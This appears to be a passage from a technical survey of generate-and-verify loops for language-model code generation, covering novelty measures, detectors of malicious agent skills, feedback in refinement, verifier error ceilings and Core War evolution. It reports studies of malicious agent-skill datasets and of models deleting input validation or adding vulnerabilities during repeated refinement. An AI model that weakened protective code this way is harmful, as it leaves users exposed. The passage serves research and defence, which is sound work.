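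A small edit deep inside a program can change many subtrees, because it changes every subtree that contains it. If a program has n distinct subtrees and an edit turns k of them into new ones, the similarity between the original and edited programs is J = (n − k)/(n + k). With n = 20 and k = 4, J is 16/24, or about 0.67, which is below a threshold of 0.7, so the edited program counts as new. With n = 200 and the same k, J is 196/204, or about 0.96, and the edited program does not count as new. A single threshold therefore lets short programs pass with much smaller edits than long ones need.

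### Moving the threshold

At τ = 1 the check accepts exact copies, since no similarity can exceed 1. At τ = 0 it rejects any candidate that shares a single subtree with an archived program. For values in between, the formula above gives the share of subtrees that must change for a copy to pass, k/n = (1 − τ)/(1 + τ). This share is about 5% at τ = 0.9, 18% at 0.7 and 33% at 0.5.

A lower threshold makes the archive more varied but requires more attempts. Suppose a generator always writes correct programs and picks at random among N structures that the check counts as different. Once the archive holds m of them, the next acceptance takes N/(N − m) attempts on average. With N = 100, the 51st program takes two attempts, the hundredth takes 100, and the full set takes about 519. Lowering the threshold reduces N, because some structures that used to count as different no longer do. If N falls to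 50, the generator can never add a 51st program. Real models produce a few structures much more often than others, so the number of attempts they need should rise sooner.

### Embeddings and written summaries

An embedding model turns a piece of code into a vector, or list of numbers, so that similar pieces of code have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses this measure to filter for novelty in a system that improves programs by having language models modify earlier ones. The filter embeds the part of the code that the language models may change and compares it with other programs in the same subpopulation. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.

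The filter runs before the program does, the reverse of the order in Hu and colleagues' loop, to avoid running near-duplicates. In a test on packing 26 circles into a square, filtering by embeddings improved the results substantially, while the second judge added little. This is unsurprising because the judge reviews only the candidates that the embeddings have flagged, so it can restore a good program but can't catch a disguised copy that scored 0.9, below the threshold. *CUCo* (2026) describes a similar filter that has no judge and rejects every program above the threshold.

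*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reuses the judge's instructions from *ShinkaEvolve*. The instructions tell the model to count a different algorithm, control flow or organisation as meaningful and to ignore trivial differences. This is closer to what a person means by "new" than any count of subtrees, but it depends on the model's judgement. The filter also did not ensure new ideas. When Lange and colleagues started ShinkaEvolve from strong solutions to ten programming contests, it raised the scores by about 2.3% on average, but its changes often stayed algorithmically close to the starting program.

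Syntax trees and code embeddings depend on the programming language. To compare vulnerable programs across languages, Ram and colleagues had a language model describe each piece of code in words and then embedded the description. They tested this on two standard collections of code clones. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random pair of clones scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

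| Collection | Embedding the code | Embedding a summary |
|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench (one language) | 0.913 | 0.855 |
| CLCDSA (several languages) | 0.903 | 0.989 |

Summaries are clearly better across languages and somewhat worse within one. They have a further weakness as a novelty check inside a single archive, because a summary mostly describes what a program does, and the behaviour check has already ensured that all the archived programs do the same thing. Summaries could distinguish these programs only if they described how each one works.

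### Measuring a whole collection

All the checks so far compare one candidate with its closest relative. For a whole dataset, Ram and colleagues use the Vendi score, which they interpret as the number of distinct samples. Given n items, let K be the table of similarities between every two of them, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

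where a term with λᵢ = 0 counts as 0. For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the items have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 1/2 and the score is exp(log 2) = 2. If the items are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. The two search programs from the worked example have s = 0.4, which gives eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3 and a score of about 1.84.

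A low average similarity can hide near-copies that a cap on the closest pair would reject. Take 100 programs made up of 50 pairs of exact copies, where programs from different pairs share nothing. Only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairings have a similarity of 1, so the average is about 0.01, which makes the set look very diverse. The Vendi score is 50, half the number of programs, and a cap at 0.7 would have rejected one program from each pair. Hu and colleagues' averages, which mostly lie below 0.5 even for tools generated without a verifier, therefore cannot rule out near-copies in the unverified sets.

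A cap can also mislead. If 100 programs share a large common core, so that every pair has a similarity of 0.65, they all pass a cap of 0.7, but the Vendi score of the collection is only about 9.4. A shared core is quite likely if the specification fixes the function's name, inputs and output format. It makes sense to use the cap to accept or reject programs one at a time, then report the Vendi score of the archive.

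The cap also makes the archive depend on the order in which programs arrive. Suppose program B has a similarity of 0.75 with both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.6 with each other. If A arrives first, the check rejects B and accepts C, so the archive holds two programs. If B arrives first, the check rejects both A and C, and the archive holds only one. Because the same candidates can produce archives of different sizes, the number of accepted programs is not a stable measure of how varied a generator's output is.

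### New structure, same method

*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) shows that structure is an unreliable guide to how a program solves its problem. In one example, two programs that plan a route through a set of cities have an AST similarity of 1.0. They differ only in that one calls a function for the smallest value, and so always goes to the nearest city, while the other calls a function for the largest and goes to the farthest. Conversely, two versions of depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a tree, look very different because one uses a loop and the other calls itself, but they visit the same nodes in the same order.

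Zhang and Lu's own measure, BehaveSim, records the sequence of partial solutions that a program goes through, such as the route so far. It then aligns the two sequences, stretching one where necessary, and adds up the distances between matched steps. With this total written as DTW, for dynamic time warping, the similarity of sequences X and Y is

1 − DTW(X, Y) / min(|X|, |Y|)

averaged over many problems and starting points. The table shows average similarities for four kinds of program pair. The embedding column is for Jina, one of three embedding methods they tested.

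| Pair of programs | AST | Code embedding | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code, different steps, same result | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Similar code, different steps, different result | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same steps, same result | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Different code, different steps, same result | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The AST and embedding scores depend on a program's text and hardly at all on its method. The table also shows why a threshold chosen for one measure doesn't suit another. Even pairs with different code and different steps average 0.84 on the embedding, so a cap of 0.7 would reject nearly everything on that measure but be moderate on ASTs.

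BehaveSim works only for algorithms that build or improve a solution step by step, and someone has to define what counts as a partial solution for each problem. But adding it to two existing systems that search for algorithms improved their results on three design tasks, so looking for varied methods seems worth the effort on those tasks.

*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that no measure can determine whether a program is structurally new in every case, because the general question is uncomputable. It proposes a practical substitute based on a program's results, memory use, operations and complexity. When GPT-4o wrote sorting programs, every working one returned correct results, so the results component did not vary and only the other components could show differences.

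A novelty check can make the generator produce structurally different programs, but it cannot supply methods that the generator never tries. *DivAlgo* (2026) compared algorithms written by models with those written by people for the same tasks. Even when steered towards representative human solutions, the models did not reproduce the full range of algorithms that people wrote.

How much a new structure matters depends on the purpose. A program with a new structure is a new test case for a scanner that matches patterns in code, even if the program's method is old. But a detector that watches what a program does may respond the same way to a hundred different structures, so an archive of a hundred structures is weak evidence that a study has covered the different methods.

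### Near-copies in training and test data

Near-copies also inflate a trained detector's score when they appear in both the training and test data. If 30% of the test samples have a near-copy in the training data, a detector that recognises all of these and 70% of the rest scores 79%, although it would catch only 70% of structurally new samples. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) explains that this inflation can be measured by training one model and comparing its scores on test data with and without such duplicates. Removing duplicates from the training data as well would produce a different model, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the test set.

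Removing exact copies can still leave many programs with similar structures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined public collections of malicious agent skills, which are agent tools built around written instructions. The 8,414 records contained 7,562 different texts, or 7,539 ignoring minor formatting differences. Wang and colleagues then replaced names, addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders and linked any two skills with a similarity score of at least 0.68. The score combines five text measures and gives the most weight to shared three-token sequences. Skills connected by a chain of links form a structural family, and there were 4,588 families. Two of the collections had no text in common, yet 26 families included skills from both and covered 42% of one collection and 63% of the other.

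A split by structural family puts each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so a detector cannot score well just by recognising a template. The families do not depend on the order in which programs arrive, unlike an archive built with a cap. However, they can form by chaining, where A resembles B and B resembles C, so all three belong together even if A and C have little in common. Wang and colleagues flagged 15 families for possible chaining, including the largest, which has 146 members. A blind review by a language model found that all 72 sampled pairs from within families shared a template, but it did not test whether the method had missed related programs.

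Such a split is still necessary when the loop has a novelty check. Programs that pass a cap of 0.7 can still share a core, as in the Vendi example, and a detector may learn to recognise that core.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (*SkillScreen*, 2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on the same data to score how likely a skill is to be malicious. They report how many benign skills it flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 99% of the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues report macro-F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Their best simple classifier uses word frequencies.

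| How the data are split | Word classifier, macro-F1 | SkillScreen, benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.932 | 6.6% |
| By structural family | 0.916 | 22.6% |
| By source | 0.665 | 50.5% |

(Huang and colleagues' random split also balances the sources.)

Keeping families apart hurts the word classifier's performance very little. SkillScreen's false alarms more than triple, but the few lowest-scoring malicious skills determine the 99% threshold, so this figure is sensitive to which skills land in the test set. The random split allows a more direct comparison. There, at its ordinary threshold, SkillScreen caught 98.8% of malicious skills whose family appeared in training and 97.4% of those whose family did not, so near-copies of attacks evidently inflated the scores only slightly.

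Unfamiliar sources are a much bigger problem, mainly for benign skills. On sources absent from training, the word classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. The family split would not reveal this problem because Wang and colleagues grouped only the malicious skills into families. They counted each benign skill as its own family, so benign near-copies can still fall on both sides of the split.

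At the same 99% target, SkillScreen flagged fewer benign skills than the alternatives. On the family split, the word classifier flagged 45.6% of benign skills, and the best of the general-purpose language models prompted as judges flagged 86.8%. But Huang and colleagues calculate that if one skill in a hundred is malicious, only about 4.5% of the skills SkillScreen flags would be malicious, so it can sort skills for human review but not block them by itself.

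One of the unfamiliar sources generates its skills from a template, and the benign and malicious versions differ only in the commands they contain. A benign version might check free disk space where the malicious one deletes files. In every training run, SkillScreen flagged all 90 benign versions along with all 90 malicious ones. GPT-5.5, which Huang and colleagues only prompted to judge each skill, flagged none of the benign versions.

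## Turning rejections into better candidates

A rejected program uses up an attempt, so a loop works better if the rejection also narrows down what to try next. How much it narrows the options depends on what the verifier returns.

### What a verifier can send back

| Feedback | Example from the sorting task | What the generator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "Rejected" | This program is wrong |
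| Error message | Line 4 uses an undefined name | The place where the program stopped |
| Failing input | [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3] instead of [1, 3, 3] | A case that every later candidate must handle |
| Failed proof step | A stated invariant may not survive a pass through the loop | The claim that needs changing |
| Nearest archived program | The merge sort already in the archive | A structure to move away from |

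Only the novelty check can return the nearest archived program. A candidate that reaches this check has already passed the behaviour check, so the loop must next prompt the model for a program with the same behaviour but a different structure.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. The loop then takes 1/p attempts on average, and it succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1, that means ten attempts on average and a 65% chance of success within ten.

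Feedback makes the probability change between rounds. If p_t is the chance that attempt t succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, then

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

If feedback raises each later attempt's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3, the average number of attempts needed falls from 10 to 1 + 0.9/0.3 = 4. If misleading feedback lowers that chance to 0.05, the average rises to 1 + 0.9/0.05 = 19.

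Attempts with feedback also use more tokens, because their prompts are longer. If each attempt uses c tokens and succeeds with probability p, a success takes c/p tokens on average, so feedback saves tokens only if it raises p by a larger factor than it raises c. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods 600,000 tokens per problem. This was enough for 96 independent programs or for 54 programs from a method that refined its earlier attempts, so the refining method used about 1.8 times as many tokens per program.

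### Where feedback helps and where it misleads

The most direct way to measure the value of feedback is to run the same loop with and without it, as Hu and colleagues did for malicious agent tools. Xu and colleagues removed parts of the feedback in programming contests that score how good a solution is. The full feedback listed error messages and the status, score and running time of individual test cases. Among programs that had failed some cases, the next attempt fully repaired 52% with full feedback, 41% without the error messages, and 36% with only the number of valid cases and the total score. Final scores also fell with less feedback, but by too little to rule out chance.

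Exact counterexamples can make a much bigger difference. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings (for example, [0-9]+ matches any run of digits). After each guess, a program returned strings that matched either the guess or the hidden pattern, but not both. In the control condition, the models received randomly chosen labelled strings instead.

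On the hardest simple patterns, which nest repetition four levels deep, the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random strings and 23.8% with counterexamples. The rate rose to 38.1% when the model also reflected on its past mistakes and repaired any guess that contradicted the examples so far. On the hardest patterns in a richer notation, the corresponding rates were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%.

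The form of the counterexamples also mattered. Liu and colleagues grouped strings that exposed the same fault, so that "S[0-9]#run" stood for the ten strings from S0#run to S9#run. On patterns with two levels of repetition, grouping raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%, although each figure comes from only 21 runs. Generating ten candidates per round and keeping the best did no better than generating one, so the gain did not come simply from more guesses.

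Feedback can also send a model in the wrong direction. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a small C program. A counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass through the loop raises or lowers a number a by one, starting from zero. The task is to find invariants that prove −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end. The model correctly proposed that a stays between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but it left out that j never exceeds m + 1. Told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced the good invariant with the conclusion it was trying to prove. A pass through the loop does not preserve that statement, since a could start the pass at m and end it at m + 1.

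Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to write out why its invariants should be enough. A language model translates the steps into logic, and a solver checks each one. Here the faulty step was "j > m, therefore j = m + 1". After LORIS identified this step in its feedback, the model added the missing bound and the proof succeeded. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs, counting any it solved at the first guess.

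More detailed feedback does not always lead to better candidates. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) presents VerIbMC, which finds loop invariants with models that run on a local machine. Adding the verifier's raw counterexamples to the prompt did not improve results and often made them worse, especially for small models. The researchers attribute this to the longer prompts, in which models tend to lose track of relevant information.

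VerIbMC therefore returns more compact feedback. It splits a rejected invariant into parts, tests each part separately and sends back three lists of what the verifier has proved, disproved or left undecided. In one example, a loop starts with x = 1 and an unknown y, and repeatedly sets y to 10 − x and then adds one to x, for as long as x ≤ 10. The aim is to prove that y < 10 at the end. The model proposes "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The whole statement fails because y could start at any value, but testing the parts separately shows that the part after "and" is a valid invariant, which a bare rejection would not reveal. Since x is at least 11 when the loop ends, this part gives y = 11 − x ≤ 0, which completes the proof.

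VerIbMC also tests simple comparisons between variables before it calls the model. Together, these techniques raised the number of problems solved by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 307 to 342 out of 499. For GPT-OSS-120B, the number rose only from 428 to 431.

Raw counterexamples failed here but succeeded with regular expressions, perhaps because those were easier to generalise from. A counterexample to a regular expression is a short string, and grouping turned many strings into one general statement. A verifier's counterexample to an invariant can be a long execution trace, from which the model has to work out the general point. The evidence favours feedback that is exact, short and as general as possible, especially for small models.

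### What repeated refinement does to security

Feedback improves only what the verifier checks, and other properties can get worse. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) asked GPT-4o to improve each of ten secure C and Java programs ten times in a row, with no verifier or person intervening. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Over the whole experiment, requests for new features produced 158 vulnerabilities, requests for efficiency 124, and a vague request to make the code better 67. Requests for better security still produced 38, partly because the model replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions.

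Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* with 24 small Python and Java programs. In 43.7% of GPT-4o's 96 chains, a static analyser found more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. For three other models, the researchers counted only critical and high-severity findings, which increased in 4.2% to 10.5% of chains. The stricter count explains at least some of the difference, so these figures do not show that the other models were safer.

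Rejecting any revision in which the analyser finds a new vulnerability is an obvious but incomplete remedy, because an analyser that looks for known bad patterns may miss the removal of a good one. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that validated user input, and the analyser did not flag the deletion. Chen and colleagues used a separate language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for hidden losses of this kind in code that GPT-5-Nano had refined.

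| What each revision had to pass | Chains with more hidden weaknesses at the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| Static analysis | 20.8% |
| Functional tests | 22.9% |
| Static analysis and tests | 12.5% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

The full system lists the parts of a program that protect it, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejects revisions that remove them. It also runs the tests and the analyser, and limits the size of each change.

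Chen and colleagues suggest that a clean scan made the model more likely to attempt riskier rewrites, but the evidence is weak. If each percentage covers 96 chains, as in their main experiment, the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% is only eight chains and could be chance. The fall to 2.1% is too large to dismiss as chance, but the full system achieved this while completing only 77% of the requested changes. The practical lesson is to state security requirements explicitly in the specification, because neither tests nor a scanner can replace them.

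### Refining or starting afresh

After a rejection, the loop can repair the candidate or discard it and write a new one. Suppose a new program succeeds with probability 0.2, its first repair with probability 0.4, and each further repair with half the probability of the one before. A loop that only repairs its first program has a 31% chance of never succeeding, however large its budget. Writing a new program every time takes five attempts on average. Trying one repair before writing each new program lowers the average to about 3.5 attempts, counting repairs.

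Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found that the success of repairs does fall off quickly. They modelled the effectiveness of attempt t as

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life is then ln 2/λ. On a set of simple Python tasks, this comes to about 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder and half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the models, all now old, lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn propose clearing the conversation and starting again once effectiveness drops below a chosen level.

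The success rate on unsolved tasks can fall with each attempt even if the chance of solving each task stays the same, because the easy tasks tend to be solved first. Suppose half the tasks have a 50% chance of success on each attempt and half have a 5% chance. The success rate is 27.5% on the first attempt, about 21% on the second and about 15% on the third. A falling rate therefore does not by itself prove that the model is stuck. A fresh start helps if the model is fixed on a bad idea, but not if the remaining tasks are just hard.

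In 2024, Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treated the choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing how well each one pays. In their method, REx, every program written so far is a machine, and playing it means asking the model to refine it. For a program that passes a share h of the tests and has already had N failed refinements, REx represents the chance that the next refinement works by the distribution

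Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

where C controls how much weight h gets. The mean of this distribution is (1 + C·h)/(2 + C + N). REx draws a random number from each program's distribution and refines the program with the highest draw, a rule known as Thompson sampling. The list always includes an empty program, and "refining" that one means starting afresh.

With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of the tests starts with a mean of 9/12 = 0.75, and one that passes half of them starts at 6/12 = 0.5. After six failed refinements, the better program's mean drops to 9/18 = 0.5, equal to the weaker program's starting mean. Because the draws are random, REx sometimes tries the weaker program earlier. On contest problems, visual puzzles and loop invariants, REx typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer model calls than the alternatives. With a large budget, it solved only modestly more problems.

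Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, extended the idea with AB-MCTS, which decides at each point in a search tree whether to write a new candidate or refine an existing one. Both methods evaluate a program mainly by its score, but two programs can pass the same share of tests even when one has a single small mistake and the other has several interacting faults.

*Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CodeTriage, a small model that reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and the text of each proposed edit. It predicts how many further repairs each edit would need to reach a working program, and the loop tries the most promising edit next. On repair problems known to have a solution, CodeTriage needed 11.5 revisions on average, against 14.6 for AB-MCTS and 16.5 for random choice. In a separate test, removing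 the test output and diagnosis raised the number of revisions from 11.8 to 13.6, so feedback helps with choosing what to repair as well as with repairing it. The advantage shrank when other language models wrote the repairs. In that setting, with a limit of 16 revisions, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%.

Xu and colleagues tested whether elaborate rules are worth using. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 contest problems, gave every method the same token budget, and scored the final programs on hidden test cases.

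| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples (best-of-N) | 96 | 1426 |
| One long chain of refinements | 36 | 1458 |
| Short chains, each started from scratch | 54 | 1560 |
| Short chains, mostly started from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |
| Version of ShinkaEvolve, with an archive | 27 | 1402 |

Refining in chains of six programs and then starting afresh did as well as anything more complicated. AB-MCTS, tested in a later batch, did not beat it either. Pereira and colleagues' work on planning lacked this equal-budget comparison, which supports refinement for a capable model. Refinement's advantage over independent samples was also clear with GPT-5.2, but not with Gemini 3 Flash. On ten contests held after Claude's knowledge cutoff, independent samples scored slightly higher than short chains started from scratch.

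### Evolutionary search and MAP-Elites

Evolutionary search keeps many programs in play at once. The verifier gives each one a score, known as its fitness, and better programs replace worse ones. If every program competes with every other, descendants of one early success soon take over. MAP-Elites prevents this by dividing programs into groups that do not compete with each other. For sorting programs, the groups might depend on memory use and on the number of comparisons. The method works as follows:

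1. Choose the features and divide their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. Generate some starting programs, score them and place each in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a program from the grid at random and make a changed copy.
4. Run the copy to measure its fitness and its features.
5. If the matching cell is empty, put the copy there. If another program occupies the cell, keep whichever has the higher fitness.
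6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

The program in each cell is called its elite. A slow sorting program that uses little memory can therefore survive beside a fast one that uses a lot, and a later change may turn the slow one into the best program of all. The grid replaces programs, unlike the archive in the basic loop, which only grows. It also keeps the programs varied in the chosen features, which may be unrelated to the structure of the code.

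AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies evolutionary search to whole codebases and has improved methods for scheduling computing hardware and multiplying matrices. *GAE* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, uses MAP-Elites. OpenEvolve picks a parent program and shows it to a language model along with several high-scoring programs. The model writes either an edit or a full rewrite. An evaluator scores the result in stages, and OpenEvolve keeps the new program only if it beats the one in its cell. Several separate populations, called islands, evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success does not dominate them all.

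Chen and Cheng point out that the grid discards a program that falls just short of the current elite, even if part of its code is valuable. Showing archived programs to the model also uses many tokens. In Xu and colleagues' version of ShinkaEvolve, these programs filled almost half of each prompt that asked for a new program. With twice the token budget, this version still scored 108 points below their own refinement method. Their version of OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below the refinement methods. Both were adaptations run on a modest budget, so these results don't rule out that archives are worthwhile in much longer searches.

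### Digital Red Queen

The specification stays fixed in all these experiments, but in security it changes as attackers and defenders respond to each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studies such an arms race in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, which runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code, and the last one running wins. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

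The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that species have to keep adapting just to keep up with others that are also adapting. The algorithm starts with one warrior and uses MAP-Elites to evolve a second that beats it. In each later round it evolves a new warrior against all the previous winners together, then adds the new winner to the list of opponents, where it stays unchanged.

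The generator, GPT-4.1 mini, produced each variation from a short manual for the game's language, an existing warrior and a request to improve it. It received no information about how that warrior had fought. Feedback influenced new warriors only through selection, which determined which existing warriors were available as parents. The grid sorted warriors by how much memory they used and how many parallel processes they started.

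Fitness rewards both surviving and eliminating other warriors. Each battle distributes as many points as there are warriors, spread evenly over time and shared at each moment among the survivors. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it receives 0.5 points and the survivor receives 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of 1,000 steps against each of 294 warriors written by people.

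| Warriors tested | Human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior, written in a single attempt | 1.7% |
| Eight independent samples, taken together | 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, taken together | 89.1%, or 96.3% with ties |
| One evolved warrior, on average | 27.9%, including ties |

Evolution had far more attempts than independent sampling, which had only eight, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from selection. There is clearer evidence that variety helped. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, so that all warriors competed for one place, performance dropped significantly, especially in later rounds.

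The evolved warriors were specialists. Nearly every human warrior lost to or tied with at least one of them, but a typical evolved warrior beat or tied with only about a quarter of the human ones. Kumar and colleagues then ran the algorithm for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human ones. Over the rounds, the winners became better on average against opponents they had never met. One evolved warrior beat 80.1% of the human warriors and tied with another 4.4%.

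Keeping past opponents also made progress steadier. Evolution against only the latest winner often led to cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against the last ten winners reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

Across the 96 runs, the winners' results against human warriors became more alike, while embeddings of their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only in the combined data, but it is another case in which varied code did not mean varied behaviour.

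Core War makes such experiments safe because its warriors are written in an artificial language for an artificial machine and cannot run anywhere else. The experiments can show how a search responds to a growing set of opponents, and in particular that success against one fixed opponent is a poor predictor of success against others. A malware generator tuned against a single detector could well have the same weakness, though Core War experiments don't test this.

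The game cannot show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such a loop. Every warrior both attacks and defends, whereas a real defender has to keep a service running, avoid false alarms and install patches without breaking anything. The simulator also gives an exact score after every battle, while attackers and defenders of real software often have only incomplete and delayed evidence of what worked.

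## What happens when the verifier is wrong

A loop stops at the first program that its verifier accepts, so a wrong acceptance ends the search with a faulty program. A wrong rejection usually leads only to another attempt. Two rates describe these errors. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts.

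### The precision ceiling

Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, and suppose that attempts are independent. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a correct program with probability a = tp and a wrong one with probability f(1 − p). The chance that it accepts anything is therefore

s = a + f(1 − p)

The loop ends with a correct program on attempt k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one. This has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Adding these probabilities for k = 1 to N gives

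P(correct program within N attempts) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the chance that an accepted program is correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts some program within N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. Their product therefore can't exceed a/s, the precision ceiling, however many attempts the loop makes.

A verifier might accept 95% of correct programs (t = 0.95) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05). If 20% of the generated programs are correct (p = 0.2), the verifier accepts a correct program on 19% of attempts (a = 0.19) and an incorrect one on 4%, so it accepts something on 23% (s = 0.23). At most about 83% of the loop's runs (a/s) can then end with a correct program. If only 2% of the generated programs are correct (p = 0.02), then a = 0.019 and s = 0.019 + 0.049 = 0.068, and the maximum falls to about 28%.

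| Maximum attempts | Correct result, p = 0.2 | Correct result, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 77% | 14% |
| 50 | 83% | 27% |
| No limit | 83% | 28% |

In the harder case there are 49 wrong candidates for every correct one, so even the 5% that the verifier wrongly accepts outnumber the correct programs. With the same verifier, a researcher who collects 1,000 accepted programs gets about 174 wrong ones in the easier case and about 721 in the harder case. A verifier's error rates alone are therefore a poor guide to how clean a dataset is, because the difficulty of the specifications matters just as much.

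At p = 0.02, accepting incorrect programs lowers the ceiling much more than rejecting correct ones. Accepting every correct program would raise the ceiling only from 28% to 29%. To reach 83%, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that this ceiling limits real code generation in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They sampled many programs for two sets of simple Python tasks, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked the accepted programs against much larger hidden test suites. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For several of these models, the ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched it however many programs they sampled.

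Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computing. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. In the worked example with p = 0.2, the average accepted program does more harm than good once the harm from a wrong one exceeds about 4.8 times the value of a correct one. With p = 0.02, that threshold drops to about 0.4 times. The models in the study are old, but every generator has some tasks on which its p is low.

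### When attempts are not independent

The formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts if the generator produces the same program more than once, because a fixed set of tests gives the same program the same result every time. Qwen produced two distinct programs in 516 attempts, so it effectively made two attempts.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. On the hard tasks left after the first few attempts, a larger share of acceptances are also false. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs became less reliable as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt was a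 fresh sample.

Feedback breaks the assumption more directly. It steers the generator towards programs that pass, which can include wrong ones, so it can change t and f between rounds as well as p.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, observed this with real bug reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both the fixes and the tests for them. Of the 229 first fixes that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the developers' hidden tests. A feedback loop then revised the other 220 fixes and got 22 to pass the generated tests, but 14 of those 22 (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. Feedback probably doesn't explain the whole increase in the failure rate, since these were bugs that the model had failed to fix at first. Still, precision measured on first attempts would have badly overstated the quality of the fixes that feedback produced.

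### Judges with the same blind spots

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026) extends the success formula to allow for some of these dependencies. It presents SPLIT, a method for dividing a fixed budget between drawing candidates and checking them. SPLIT estimates task difficulty and the verifier's error rates from a small labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. It then predicts the success of each possible plan and picks the best.

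The data came from public releases covering seven benchmarks in maths, science, code and software repair, with 26 models, 175 agent systems and six kinds of real verifier. Iyengar also reran 80,403 programming-contest solutions to get their test results. On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT still assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so the results apply to repeated sampling but not directly to loops with feedback.

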